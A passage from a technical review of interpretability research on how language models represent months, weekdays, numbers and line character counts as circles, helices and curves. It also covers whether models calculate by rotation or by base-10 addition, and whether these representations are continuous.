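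The statistics of the training data also cannot explain every circle. Prieto and colleagues point out that in modular addition each pair of numbers occurs only once, so no number is associated with any other, yet networks still learn circles because they need the cosine and sine to calculate. They call these value-coding features, as opposed to presence-coding features, which indicate that a particular word is present. They also trained a network to give the compass direction from one American city to another, again without repeating any pair. A linear map fitted to some of the cities explained 98 per cent of the variance in the coordinates of the others. They propose distinguishing the two kinds of feature by checking whether an arrangement matches the correlations in the data. This check is inconclusive for the months, because a circle learned from word counts could have the same order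 as one learned for calculating dates.

Prompts that contradict the usual order separate the explanations better. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) gave Gemma and Qwen models prompts with a structure that conflicted with the one learned in training. In the larger models, the arrangement of the activations had a similarity of 0.6 to 0.9 to the structure in the prompt and almost none to the familiar one. The effect was weaker or reversed in smaller models. A fixed table of training statistics cannot contain an order that the prompt introduces, so the larger models must have derived it while processing the text. David and Fomin leave open whether a model builds the new arrangement from scratch or adapts a stored one. For a similar experiment with random walks on a grid, Karkada and colleagues suggest that models may compute co-occurrence statistics within the prompt, which would extend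 their theory to such cases.

The reply is most persuasive about what happens after the circle forms. Text alone can produce the circle, and training can then build circuits that use it. Engels and colleagues found signs of this in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, whose answers to calendar questions changed when the researchers moved the activations to a different point on the circle.

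## Do language models calculate by moving around these circles?

A model could use a circle of months to calculate in two ways. It could find the month six months after August by rotating the point for August half a circle, to February. Small networks trained on modular addition combine angles in much this way. A model could also use the point only to identify the month, and do the calculation by another method. Research on ordinary sums came first and supplied the methods and part of the answer for calendar questions.

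### Circles for ordinary numbers

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 XL further on sums of two numbers up to 260, in phrases such as "Put together 15 and 93". It then answered 99.7 per cent of new sums correctly. GPT-2 XL has a single token for every number up to 520, so it scores all possible answers in one step. The researchers split each layer's contribution to these scores into waves along the number line.

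Among the short waves, only those with periods near 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out. A wave with period 2 raises the scores of all even or all odd numbers, and a wave with period 10 favours numbers with a particular last digit. The wave with period 2.5 completes two cycles every five numbers, so it depends only on the remainder after division by 5. MLP layers also contributed long waves, which raise the scores of all numbers near the answer.

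For 15 + 93, the long waves peak near 108 but not exactly there. The wave with period 2 is highest at even numbers, and the waves with periods 5 and 2.5 are highest at numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Only numbers ending in 8 meet both conditions. The nearest other candidates are 98 and 118, so the rough estimate from the long waves is enough to pick out 108. In this example, the five largest waves together gave the right answer.

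The errors changed as expected when the researchers removed some of the waves. Without the long waves in the MLP outputs, accuracy fell to 36 per cent, and the answers were typically wrong by 10, 50 or 100. Without the short waves in the attention outputs, accuracy fell to 78 per cent, and the errors were smaller than 6. Removing the short waves from both kinds of layer reduced accuracy to 27 per cent.

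After ordinary pretraining, the vectors for number tokens already contain the same periods, before the model is trained on sums. Two components that vary as the cosine and sine of a number at one period place the numbers on a circle, and the pair is called a Fourier feature. These features make addition easier to learn. GPT-2 small, trained on sums from random weights, got 54 per cent of new sums right. When Zhou and colleagues gave it the pretrained token vectors and kept them fixed, it got 100 per cent right in all five runs.

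Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B without training them further. They modelled the internal state for a number *a* as one component that grows with *a*, plus a cosine and a sine of *a* at each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this shape a helix. At period 2 the sine is zero for every whole number, so the circle has only two points, one for even numbers and one for odd.

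They then replaced GPT-J's state at the first number of a sum with the state their helix formula gives for a different number. This raised the score of the new sum's answer by 7.2 on average, compared with 8.3 when they used GPT-J's real state for the different number. Nine principal components, which match the helix in dimensions, raised it by 6.1, and a polynomial curve raised it by 3.1. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no such effect. The helix therefore captures most of what GPT-J uses to add, although the principal components did better on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5.

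In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token of the sum. MLP layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for a + b there, and later layers convert it into the answer. On the circle with period 10, for example, 15 lies at 180 degrees and 93 at 108 degrees. Adding the angles gives 288 degrees, the position of every number ending in 8. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the Clock algorithm on several periods at once.

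The experiments in "Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" show the helices for a and b going into a group of MLP layers and the helix for a + b coming out. The paper conjectures that the layers add the angles using the trigonometric identities for the cosine and sine of a sum, but the experiments could not isolate that calculation. The helices alone don't establish it, because the Pizza algorithm found in small networks also starts and ends with circles but has less symmetry in between. The evidence is also weaker for Llama-3.1-8B, in which the helix for a + b had less influence on the answer.

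### Periodic patterns without usable remainders

Number vectors can contain a periodic pattern without giving a model a usable circle. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined the vectors for the numbers from 0 to 999 in many systems, including transformers, recurrent networks and word embedding models, and found strong waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 in all of them. The waves even appeared in a count of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because writers favour round numbers.

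The researchers then tested whether a simple linear classifier could predict a number's last digit, or its remainder after division by other numbers, from the number's vector. They trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of text. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the classifier scored 96 on a transformer's vectors for telling even numbers from odd and 85 for the last digit. It scored 95 and 78 on the vectors of a modern recurrent network. It stayed at chance on both tasks with an LSTM, an older recurrent design, although the LSTM's wave with period 10 was stronger than the transformer's.

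A strong wave with period 10 means only that the average vectors for the ten last digits differ. Numbers with the same last digit may still be so scattered that the ten groups overlap. Suppose a model places each number on a line, at its last digit plus B times its number of complete tens. If B is 0.01, numbers ending in 7 lie between 7 and 8, and the digit is easy to read. If B is 1, 47 and 38 both lie at 11. The wave with period 10 is equally strong in both cases, because changing B moves the averages for all ten digits by the same amount.

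Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random according to the overall frequencies, which removed any connection between a number and its context. The waves in the transformer's vectors hardly changed, but the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. When they instead gave each text the numbers from a different text, in their original order, the score for the last digit fell from 85 to 29. The waves therefore require only the frequencies of the numbers, while readable remainders depend on the contexts in which numbers appear and on the other numbers near them.

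Readable remainders are nevertheless common in large language models. Scores for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect in models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters. The finding weakens inferences from the waves alone, but not the evidence from the patching experiments on GPT-J, which measured effects on the answers.

The useful periods come from the decimal system. In the controlled experiments, remainders after division by 3, 7 and 9 could be read with only near-chance accuracy. When the researchers trained networks from scratch on addition in base 15, the readable remainders were those for 3, 5 and 15. A language model's number vectors are therefore well suited to finding a last digit but of little help in finding a remainder after division by 7, which a question about weekdays requires.

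### Changing the day on the circle

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles of days and months to answer calendar questions. Their prompts had the form "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is", with intervals of up to seven days or twelve months. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. But neither model did well when the same problems were written as explicit modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7).

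The researchers took the model's state at the word for the starting day or month and reduced it to its five leading principal components. They then fitted a linear map from these components to a circle with the days or months in calendar order. To change Monday to Thursday, for example, they set the point on the circle to Thursday's position and replaced everything else in the state with its average over all the prompts. They then measured whether the answer that follows from Thursday became more likely than the one that follows from Monday.

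In the early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the entire state with the one from a prompt about Thursday. It usually worked better than replacing all five components and leaving the rest unchanged. The position on the circle therefore gives the later layers enough information to identify the day or month the question starts from. The researchers averaged out the rest of the state because a model may have backup mechanisms that would otherwise hide the circle's effect. As a result, the experiment does not show how much the model relies on the circle when other information about the day is available.

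The result does not depend on fitting the circle to these questions. In Mistral 7B, a plane that a sparse autoencoder had found in general text worked nearly as well as the fitted circle at the layer where it was found. Two layers earlier, that plane still changed the answers, but the circle fitted to the questions at the original layer did not. The researchers also moved the point inside and outside the circle, and concluded that the angle is what encodes the day.

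The effect disappears once the model has copied the day to the last token of the prompt, at about layers 15 to 17. MLP layers there compute the answer. In Mistral 7B, the researchers found a clear circle for the answer at layer 25, after subtracting what the starting day and the interval could each explain separately. As in GPT-J's sums, the input and the answer are both represented on circles, but the steps between them have not been observed.

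The individual answers count against an exact rotation on weekdays. An exact rotation would treat all seven days alike, so a given interval would be equally difficult from any of them. Llama 3 8B correctly answered all seven questions starting from Wednesday but only two of the seven starting from Thursday. From Thursday, it answered "Tuesday" for every interval from one to six days. Mistral's mistakes about months were more regular, with 17 of its 19 wrong answers one month too early. A rotation that falls slightly short could produce these errors, but so could an ordinary sum that is too small by one.

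These experiments establish that the models use the circle to identify the starting day, but not that they calculate by rotating it. Later work has sometimes treated the experiments as evidence of rotation. For example, Berdnikov and Liokumovich describe models as solving weekday questions by rotating the circle.

### Adding months in base 10

*Arithmetic in the Wild* examined the step in between in Llama-3.1-8B, using plain sums and questions about months, weekdays and hours. Intervals could span up to two full cycles, such as 24 months. Within the first cycle, the model correctly answered 82 per cent of the month questions, 92 per cent of the weekday questions and 97 per cent of the hour questions.

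To locate the calculation, the researchers searched the last token's state for small subspaces that carry the starting month, the interval or the answer. They copied the contents of one subspace from a prompt about October into the prompt "two months after April". If that subspace carries the starting month, the answer should change from June to December. They trained the subspaces to produce such effects and tested them on new pairs of prompts.

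Just before the MLP of layer 18, they could change either the starting point or the interval on its own, with success rates of 93 to 99 per cent across the three calendar and clock tasks. Just after that MLP, this no longer worked well, and the success rate on the months task fell by about 80 percentage points. From that point in the network onwards, they could change the answer directly. The MLP of layer 18 therefore does much of the combining of the two inputs, and the same layer was important for plain sums.

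The next experiment tests whether the model rotates around the month circle or uses ordinary addition. The sums 3 and 15 both correspond to March, so they have the same position on a circle of twelve months, but they remain different if the model adds ordinary numbers first. The researchers copied the relevant part of the state after layer 18 from month questions into plain sums. When the month question asked for six months after August, the model tended to answer 14. It also distinguished between sums such as 3 and 15, and the copied state never made it more likely to name a month. More than 60 per cent of these interventions produced the predicted sum, counting answers that were too large by exactly 100.

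The extra 100 probably arises because calendar questions never require a hundreds digit. The part of the state that the researchers copied would then set only the last two digits, and the hundreds digit would come from the sum they copied it into. This unexpected pattern is consistent with a model that stores these intermediate results as numbers in base 10.

Copying also worked in the opposite direction. When the researchers inserted the state from "6 + 8 =" into a month question, the model answered "February". Across different sums, it gave the matching month about as often as it normally answers month questions correctly. This is stronger evidence than the search for subspaces, because the researchers trained the subspaces for each task separately, not for transfer between tasks. The model's state sometimes held the correct sum even when its answer to a month question was wrong. When the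 researchers copied the state from questions it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, into a plain sum, the model gave the right total (30 in this example) in 63 per cent of the interventions.

### Twenty-eight neurons

The researchers found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of the layer's neurons, that write strongly to the subspace for the answer to plain sums. All but one of the neurons that met the same criterion for months, weekdays or hours were among these 28. The table gives the model's accuracy, in per cent, on plain sums and on calendar and clock questions within one cycle.

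| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 neurons kept in layer 18 | The 28 neurons removed | Their signs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sums | 95 | 86 | 24 | 3 |
| Months | 81 | 78 | 37 | 15 |
| Weekdays | 92 | 90 | 41 | 20 |
| Hours | 93 | 81 | 51 | 16 |

On every task, removing the 28 neurons harms performance far more than removing all the others in the layer. The model therefore uses the same neurons for plain sums and calendar questions. It still answers many questions without them, so other parts of the model must also contribute.

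Each neuron's activity repeats with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 as the sum increases, and the neuron writes to the plane with that period. None of the periods is 7, 12 or 24. Each neuron in Llama's MLPs uses two separate sets of weights to read two quantities from the residual stream, then multiplies them. For calendar and clock questions, 17 of the 28 neurons mainly read the starting point with one set and the interval with the other. The product could supply terms such as cos(wa) cos(wb), which the identities for adding angles require. The researchers suggest that the split makes use of this multiplication. Their account of how a language model could add angles is more concrete than the one from the work on GPT-J.

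Neurons with the same period work together. Six neurons have period 5, and each writes in its own direction in the same plane. For the time four hours after 18:00, their combined output points approximately to the position of 22 on the period-5 circle. This resembles a family of curve detectors feeding a later layer, with the last digit of a number in place of an orientation. However, the six neurons cannot be exact copies of one another under the group Z₅. That group permutes neurons in sets of five or leaves them fixed, so at least one of the six would be fixed and would not respond to changes in the remainder. The criterion may also have missed some members of the family.

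To test the planes more directly, the researchers fitted circles to the model's states on plain sums only, then used those circles to change its answers to calendar questions. They moved the point on each circle to the position for a chosen sum. If the question asks which month is four months after March, the sum is 3 + 4 = 7, and changing it to 6 should change the answer from July to June. Averaged over many prompts, the answers moved to the chosen month.

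The researchers had to multiply the normal radius of each circle by ten to steer the model. Even then, steering worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". Such a large change puts the model into unusual states, and the researchers acknowledge that these features alone may not override the rest of the computation. The exchange between month questions and sums is better evidence for addition in base 10 than the steering, because it copies states the model itself produced.

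### Where the circle of months returns

If Llama rotated the circle of months to find the answer, the circle should be visible at the last token when the answer first appears. The researchers could change the answer from layer 18 onwards, but could not reliably find a circle for it until layers 22 to 25. This is consistent with the model calculating in ordinary numbers and later converting the result back into months. But the researchers searched only the five leading principal components, so they may have missed an earlier circle. In Mistral 7B, the answer's circle was not visible in the leading components until Engels and colleagues subtracted the effects of the day and the interval.

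The model's errors also suggest that it treats the calendar as having a beginning and an end. A rotation would handle four months after January and four months after November in the same way. But Llama-3.1-8B answered every month question correctly when the answer fell within the same year, and only 55 per cent when it fell past December. Longer intervals account for some of this difference, since accuracy was 68 per cent when the starting month's number and the interval added up to between 13 and 24, and 31 per cent when they added up to between 25 and 36.

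Not every model has this weakness. Engels and colleagues asked 144 month questions, 78 of which continue past December, and Llama 3 8B answered 77 of those 78 correctly. That model is closely related to Llama-3.1-8B, but the studies worded their questions differently, and wording can greatly affect accuracy. When *Arithmetic in the Wild* rephrased a month question as one about a pregnant woman's due date, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 81 to 19 per cent. A model could also do well past December by using ordinary addition, provided it then reliably converts 14 to February.

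Weekdays fit the account less well than months. August is the eighth month by convention, but the days of the week have no equally fixed numbering. When the researchers copied states from weekday questions into sums, the answers were consistently four higher than expected with Monday as 1. Their steering experiment worked best when they counted Saturday as 0. They call this messy and do not claim to understand how the model numbers the days, although removing the 28 neurons clearly makes its answers worse.

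### A position can serve as a label

The two sets of experiments are compatible because they examine different stages. Engels and colleagues changed the circle at the starting word, mostly before the model had copied the information elsewhere. *Arithmetic in the Wild* studied the last token, where the model combines that information with the interval. Later layers can use the point's position on the circle to identify the month as August and convert it to the number 8. Moving the point to September changes the 8 to a 9, so the answer to "six months after" changes from February to March. A model that instead rotated the circle by six months would give the same answers.

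Showing that a model calculates by rotation therefore requires both a successful intervention on the circle and an examination of an intermediate stage at which rotation and competing explanations predict different states. In Llama-3.1-8B, the sums 3 and 15 provided such a case, and the result favoured addition.

The base-10 planes also cannot represent the symmetry of the months. On the circle with period 10, no single rotation corresponds to "the next month" throughout the year. Advancing the starting month by one usually turns the point for the sum forward by 36 degrees. If all twelve steps did this, the point would turn 432 degrees and end 72 degrees from where it started, although the month would be the same. Llama avoids this contradiction because the number for the month drops from 12 to 1 between December and January, which turns the point back by 36 degrees.

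Llama's intermediate sum instead has the symmetry of ordinary counting, in which adding one to an input adds one to the result. The symmetry of the calendar reappears only if the model converts the sum correctly at the end. *Arithmetic in the Wild* does not analyse how the model does this. The model could calculate a remainder or rely on learned associations, such as 14 with February. The decline in accuracy for larger sums is consistent with either method.

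The evidence that models add in base 10 and then convert the result comes only from Llama-3.1-8B, and the study covers only questions that count forward. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use their circles to identify the starting day or month, but the experiments on them don't show what the models do next. Even for plain sums, the detailed account of what attention heads and MLP layers do comes from GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that a model such as Gemma 2 9B, which splits numbers into separate digits, needs extra steps to combine them.

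## Are the representations continuous or a set of separate points?

A model that uses the circle of weekdays only to look up a day needs no more than seven distinguishable points. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 also represent angles between their ten preferred orientations. According to *Curve Detectors*, a detector's activation falls to near zero when a curve is roughly 45 degrees from its preferred orientation. Neighbouring detectors are about 36 degrees apart, so a curve 10 degrees past one detector's preferred orientation activates both that detector and, more weakly, the next. The relative strength of the two activations indicates the curve's angle.

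Whether the representations are continuous affects which symmetry a network can have. Seven separate points, one for each day of the week, can have at most the symmetry of the group Z₇, whose smallest step is one day. A family of features that also represents the values between its members can be equivariant to rotation by any angle, at least approximately. In a language model, the positions between the named points should therefore also be meaningful if the representation is a true counterpart of the curve detectors in vision networks.

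For a model's representation of the days of the week to be continuous, some inputs would have to produce activations between those for two days, and later layers would have to treat those activations as intermediate values. A plot of the seven days can't show this, because one can draw a smooth curve through any seven points.

### Early evidence for a continuous week

In the first plots from GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lay at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between neighbours. To look for intermediate points, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" for each day, and projected the layer 30 activations onto the plane of the day names. The "very late" phrases were shifted towards the next day and the "very early" phrases towards the previous one. "Morning" and "evening" had similar effects. They concluded that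 the circle reflects a continuous notion of time, but they did not try phrases unrelated to time or test whether the shifts affect the model's output.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the circle with the model's answers. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the layer-28 activations of all questions with the same answer, and joined the seven averages with a smooth curve (a spline). They did the same with the answers, treating the probabilities of the seven days as the coordinates of a point. The answers also form a loop, because the model gives most of the probability to one day and most of the rest to its neighbours.

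The researchers then moved the activation along the spline in 50 steps. As it moved from Monday to Thursday, the probability shifted smoothly through Tuesday and Wednesday. When they moved the activation along a straight line, which is the usual way to steer a model, the probability jumped between days that are not adjacent. They measured how far the answers deviated from the loop of normal answers, and the spline scored 0.34 and the straight line 0.93. They also searched for activations that would make the answers follow the loop. The path they found matched the spline with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line.

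Part of this result follows from how the researchers built the curve. The spline passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, so we would expect the model to give those answers along it. Wurgaft and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between distances along the two loops, but those are distances between the seven days. Any two loops with the days evenly spaced and in the same order would have a correlation of 1, whatever lay between the days.

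### Seven regions of low sensitivity

A language model's output is much more sensitive to some changes in its internal state than to others. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually shifted the state after the first layer from one prompt's activation to another's. The output hardly changed within certain regions and changed sharply at their boundaries, and a path between two prompts typically crossed only one boundary. Untrained models had no such regions, and the boundaries became sharper with training and model size. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) calls this insensitivity an activation plateau and notes that the states a model normally reaches resist small changes, more strongly when more layers separate the change from the measurement.

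*Spokes, not a Ring* used this to test the weekdays. Equal steps around the ring should have roughly equal effects if it is a continuous scale, but small effects near each day and large ones in between if it consists of seven separate states. The researchers averaged Llama-3.1-8B's activations for each day over 20 sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" and joined the averages with a spline, as Wurgaft and colleagues did. They then moved the weekday token's layer-2 activation around the ring and recorded the model's state and prediction at the end of the sentence. They avoided calendar questions because having to answer with a weekday might itself force the model into seven distinct outcomes.

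The prediction stayed almost constant near each day and changed rapidly between days. The same contrast appeared in the model's state and grew from layer to layer. The researchers also computed the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how the layer-28 state responds to any small change at layer 2. Its overall size had a minimum at each of the seven days, and these minima extended outwards beyond the ring like spokes. The table gives the sensitivity between days divided by the sensitivity at the days, so 1 means no difference.

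| Direction of the small change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction unrelated to the ring | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

In Llama and Mistral, the positions between days are more sensitive in every direction than the positions of the days themselves, as expected for states that ordinary text does not produce. The overall difference is modest, at 12 per cent in Llama. GPT-2 XL shows only weak steps along the ring and no such difference in the other directions, so it offers little evidence that the positions between days lie outside the states that ordinary text produces.

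The steps might also occur because the vocabulary contains seven names for days and none for anything in between. When the researchers excluded the weekday tokens from the predictions, the effect became much smaller, but seven peaks remained. The tokens whose scores followed the sevenfold pattern most closely were not weekdays, and their output vectors were no more similar to the weekday vectors than those of random tokens were.

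### Why early and late steering give different pictures

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so little processing remains after a change at layer 28. At that depth, the state at the end of a question mostly encodes the answer the model is about to give. Suppose this state favours Tuesday over Wednesday by 55 to 1 at one point on the ring, and Wednesday over Tuesday by the same odds at the next. If the remaining layers are approximately linear, the logarithm of the odds changes at a constant rate between the two points. Ignoring the other days, Tuesday's probability is 88 per cent after a quarter of the distance, 50 per cent at the midpoint and 12 per cent after three quarters. The probability changes smoothly, but the midpoint represents an even chance of two answers and need not represent a time between Tuesday and Wednesday.

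A change at layer 2 passes through almost the whole network. Later layers can pull a state near Tuesday back to Tuesday, which produces a plateau, and amplify small differences near the boundary between two days. *Spokes, not a Ring* used the same questions as Wurgaft and colleagues and found that changing the weekday in the question at layer 2 produced steps, while changing the answer at layer 28 produced a smooth transition.

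At layer 2, the model has not yet computed the answer. A classifier identified the answer from the last token at that layer in only 12 per cent of cases, which is below chance, and its accuracy did not exceed 80 per cent until layer 18. Changing the weekday in the question worked about 70 per cent of the time up to layer 14 and not at all by layer 22. The experiment at layer 2 therefore changes the day that the model calculates from, while the deeper one changes the result. The smooth steering is still a good way to control the answer, but it is weak evidence that the model represents anything between two days.

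### Looking for inputs between two days

A spline is a guess about the path between two points. If the model's intermediate values lay on an arc of a different shape, the spline would pass through representations the model doesn't normally produce, even though intermediate values existed. *Spokes, not a Ring* therefore also searched for text that produces a representation between two days, beginning with the time of day.

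The researchers used sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 clock times and all seven days, and examined the activation at the weekday. The model represented the time clearly, but in a different direction from the day. The first principal component varied almost entirely with the hour, and the second and third contained the ring of days. Almost all the variation among the average activations for different hours (99.8 per cent) lay outside the plane of the ring.

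The small remainder shifted the points as Engels and colleagues had reported, toward the previous day for early times and toward the next day for late times. But the largest shift was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If position on the ring represented time, with noon at each day's average position, late evening should be about 25 degrees past that position. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. The early evidence for continuity was therefore a real but small effect that is not specific to time.

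A small shift could still matter if later layers used it. To test this, the researchers took sentences that stop just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and calculated the model's average predicted hour. Moving the activation halfway along the ring towards the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Equally large changes along the part of the difference between "late" and "early" that does not follow the ring moved the prediction 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier. The model therefore uses its information about the time of day, but doesn't take it from the position on the ring.

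Positions between two days might instead represent uncertainty about which day is meant. The researchers varied sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" from certainty about one day to certainty about the other. As the two days became equally likely, the activation moved 21 to 27 per cent of the way towards the centre of the ring but stayed in line with one of the days. For days two apart, the typical offset from the nearest day hardly changed, at 0.19 and 0.22 of a day's step. When the other day became more likely, most activations lay in that day's direction. The researchers analysed the two clusters separately because an average over both could fall between the days even though few individual activations did. The result held for five other ways of expressing uncertainty, but it is less clear for adjacent days, whose clusters are too close together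 to separate cleanly.

The last search used the 49,678 excerpts of web text that end in a weekday. After the researchers subtracted the shift that context causes in all seven days alike, the activations formed seven clusters and did not systematically fill the gaps between them. This search cannot capture a time of day that follows the weekday, as in "Monday night", because the model has not yet processed it at the weekday's token. The time of day is unlikely to appear on the ring later, however, because the ring shrinks to about a tenth of its size at the following tokens.

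Seven separate points in calendar order therefore describe the weekdays better than a continuous ring does. The researchers acknowledge that weekdays are especially likely to give this result because there are only seven of them, and they leave continuous quantities such as colour to future work. Another experiment by Wurgaft and colleagues suggests that the result depends on the quantity. They trained a small recurrent network on video of a car climbing out of a valley and fitted a curve to the network's activations for different positions of the car. Moving along this curve moved the car smoothly up the hill in the decoded pictures, while a straight path produced blurred or ambiguous cars. Unlike days, the car's positions cover a continuous range, and the training video showed intermediate positions.

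### Counting the characters in a line

A similar case exists in a language model. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, predicts line breaks in text with a fixed maximum line length. The model has to estimate how many characters the current line contains, compare this with the length of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word fits. In one example, lines have at most 50 characters and the current one has 42. The word "tin" would bring it to 46, but "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model must start a new line. The input contains only tokens, which do not indicate how many characters they stand for.

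Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, then searched a large dictionary of features and found ten that varied with the character count. Each responds to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and rises and falls smoothly across it. For most counts, two features are active, and their relative strengths narrow down the count, just as two curve detectors together indicate an angle. The researchers themselves compare the features with both curve detectors and place cells, which are neurons in animal brains that respond to particular locations.

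When the researchers averaged the layer-2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150, six dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variance. In these dimensions the averages form a long, twisting curve, with the ten features spaced along it. The features alone reproduce the curve closely, even at counts between their peaks, though with slight kinks near each feature. A classifier that estimates the count from the activation is typically wrong by about five characters, so neighbouring counts overlap, unlike the weekdays, which form isolated clusters.

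A single direction in the residual stream predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, but this test alone would not have revealed the curve. A curve can advance steadily in one direction while it bends in others, so a high R² doesn't show that the model stores the count along a straight line.

The model also depends on these six dimensions. Removing them from one early layer had a large effect on its predictions only where the next token was a line break. In the example with "aluminum", the researchers replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts, leaving the rest of the state unchanged. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when they replaced only the part in the six dimensions. The test used the full range of counts, not only those at which a feature peaks. However, the researchers did not measure sensitivity from one count to the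 next, as *Spokes, not a Ring* did between days.

The ten features come from a dictionary rather than being individual neurons, and this dictionary, like a sparse autoencoder's, breaks a curve into pieces. Dictionaries of different sizes produced features with very similar ranges, which suggests that the division is not arbitrary. Some features split further, though. Of three that respond to counts of roughly 20 to 45, one is active at all line widths, one mainly on wide lines, and one mainly near the end of the line.

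### Subtraction by rotation

The model stores the line width at the line-break tokens, on a separate curve. To find how much room is left, attention heads use their query and key matrices to compare the count at the current token with the width at an earlier one. GPT-2's helix would let a head look back a fixed number of tokens in the same way. In the simplest case both curves are circles, and the matrices rotate one relative to the other by the angle for, say, five characters. The attention score is then largest when exactly five characters remain, whatever the width. If the counts lay on a straight line, the score would be a product of the two numbers, which has no peak at a particular difference.

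Gurnee and colleagues found this kind of rotation in the weights of several heads, which they call boundary heads. In the residual stream, the vectors for a count and for the same width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. One boundary head's matrices align the vector for each count with the vector for a slightly larger width, so that their similarity is close to 1. The head therefore attends to the line break when the current line is almost full, whatever its width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

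One head cannot distinguish all the distances that matter, because it responds about the same way to five remaining characters as to 17. The model uses about three heads in a layer, which apply the same operation with different offsets. Each head's output varies most over a different range of distances, and the sum of the outputs separates all the distances that matter. Each head's output lies almost on a line, while the sum forms a curve in two dimensions. As before, removing these two dimensions mainly affected the prediction of line breaks. Replacing the average activation for one distance with that for another changed whether the model predicted a line break.

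The researchers also used the mechanism to predict a mistake. Heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to the string "@@", which marks sections in lists of code changes. Inserting it into the "aluminum" example without changing the line's length drew the heads' attention away and disrupted the line-break prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect. The most disruptive strings mostly came from code, and the disruption correlated with how much attention they drew.

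This is the closest parallel so far to InceptionV1's curve circuits in a large language model trained on ordinary text. The weight between two curve detectors depends on the difference between their orientations, much as a boundary head's score depends mainly on the difference between a count and a width. The heads also resemble a feature family, since each applies the same comparison at a different distance. The model learned this comparison for a task common in its training data, whereas the small networks that add modulo 113 were trained only on such sums.

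Not every curve in several dimensions allows this comparison, because in general no linear map slides a curve along itself. Gurnee and colleagues show that such a map exists if the points lie on a closed loop and the similarity of any two depends only on the distance between them. The table of similarities is then circulant, like the idealised table for the months, and a shift remains a linear map when only the largest Fourier modes are kept. Dropping the other modes also makes the curve ripple, so each point is similar to its neighbours, dissimilar to points somewhat further away and slightly similar again to points beyond those. The model's count vectors show this pattern. Gurnee and colleagues also cite a later analysis in which Gorton found such ripples in the curve detector features of InceptionV1.

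### Where the shift symmetry fails

Character counts, like years, have a beginning and an end, so shifts do not form a group acting on them. The proof about sliding a curve along itself applies to a closed loop, and its result is only approximate for a curve with ends. This matters little for a boundary head, which only has to compare counts and widths within the range found in documents.

The features for large counts also respond to a broader range than those for small counts, so shifting the feature for 20 characters does not produce the feature for 100. If the ranges grew in exact proportion to the count, the features would be shifted copies of one another on a logarithmic scale, and the symmetry would be multiplication instead of addition. But a head that rotated such a scale would detect a fixed ratio, such as a line that is 90 per cent full, while the model has to detect a fixed difference,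 such as nine characters left. The measured curve is closer to the additive case. Fourier components, which assume equal spacing, explain at most 10 per cent less of its variance than the same number of principal components, which explain the most variance possible.

The way the model counts may explain the widening. Several heads in the first layer estimate the count by multiplying the number of tokens since the last line break by the average token length, about four characters, and then correct for unusually long or short tokens. One head attends to the line break for about the first four tokens, and during that time its output supports counts of 5 to 20. Once it stops attending to the line break, its output supports a count of about 40. Five such heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads across the first two layers raise this to 0.97. Errors in such an estimate would tend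 to accumulate along the line, so broader features for larger counts would match the model's growing uncertainty. Gurnee and colleagues do not test this explanation. They suggest that the start of the line serves as a fixed point from which the features spread out.

Curve detectors depart from exact symmetry less systematically. Their spacing is uneven, but they do not become steadily broader from one end of a scale to the other, because orientation has no ends. InceptionV1's circle detectors, which range from small to large, are a closer counterpart to the representation of character count. Size and character count both have a minimum, and the image or the line of text limits their maximum.

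## Does the idea help where no symmetry is known in advance?

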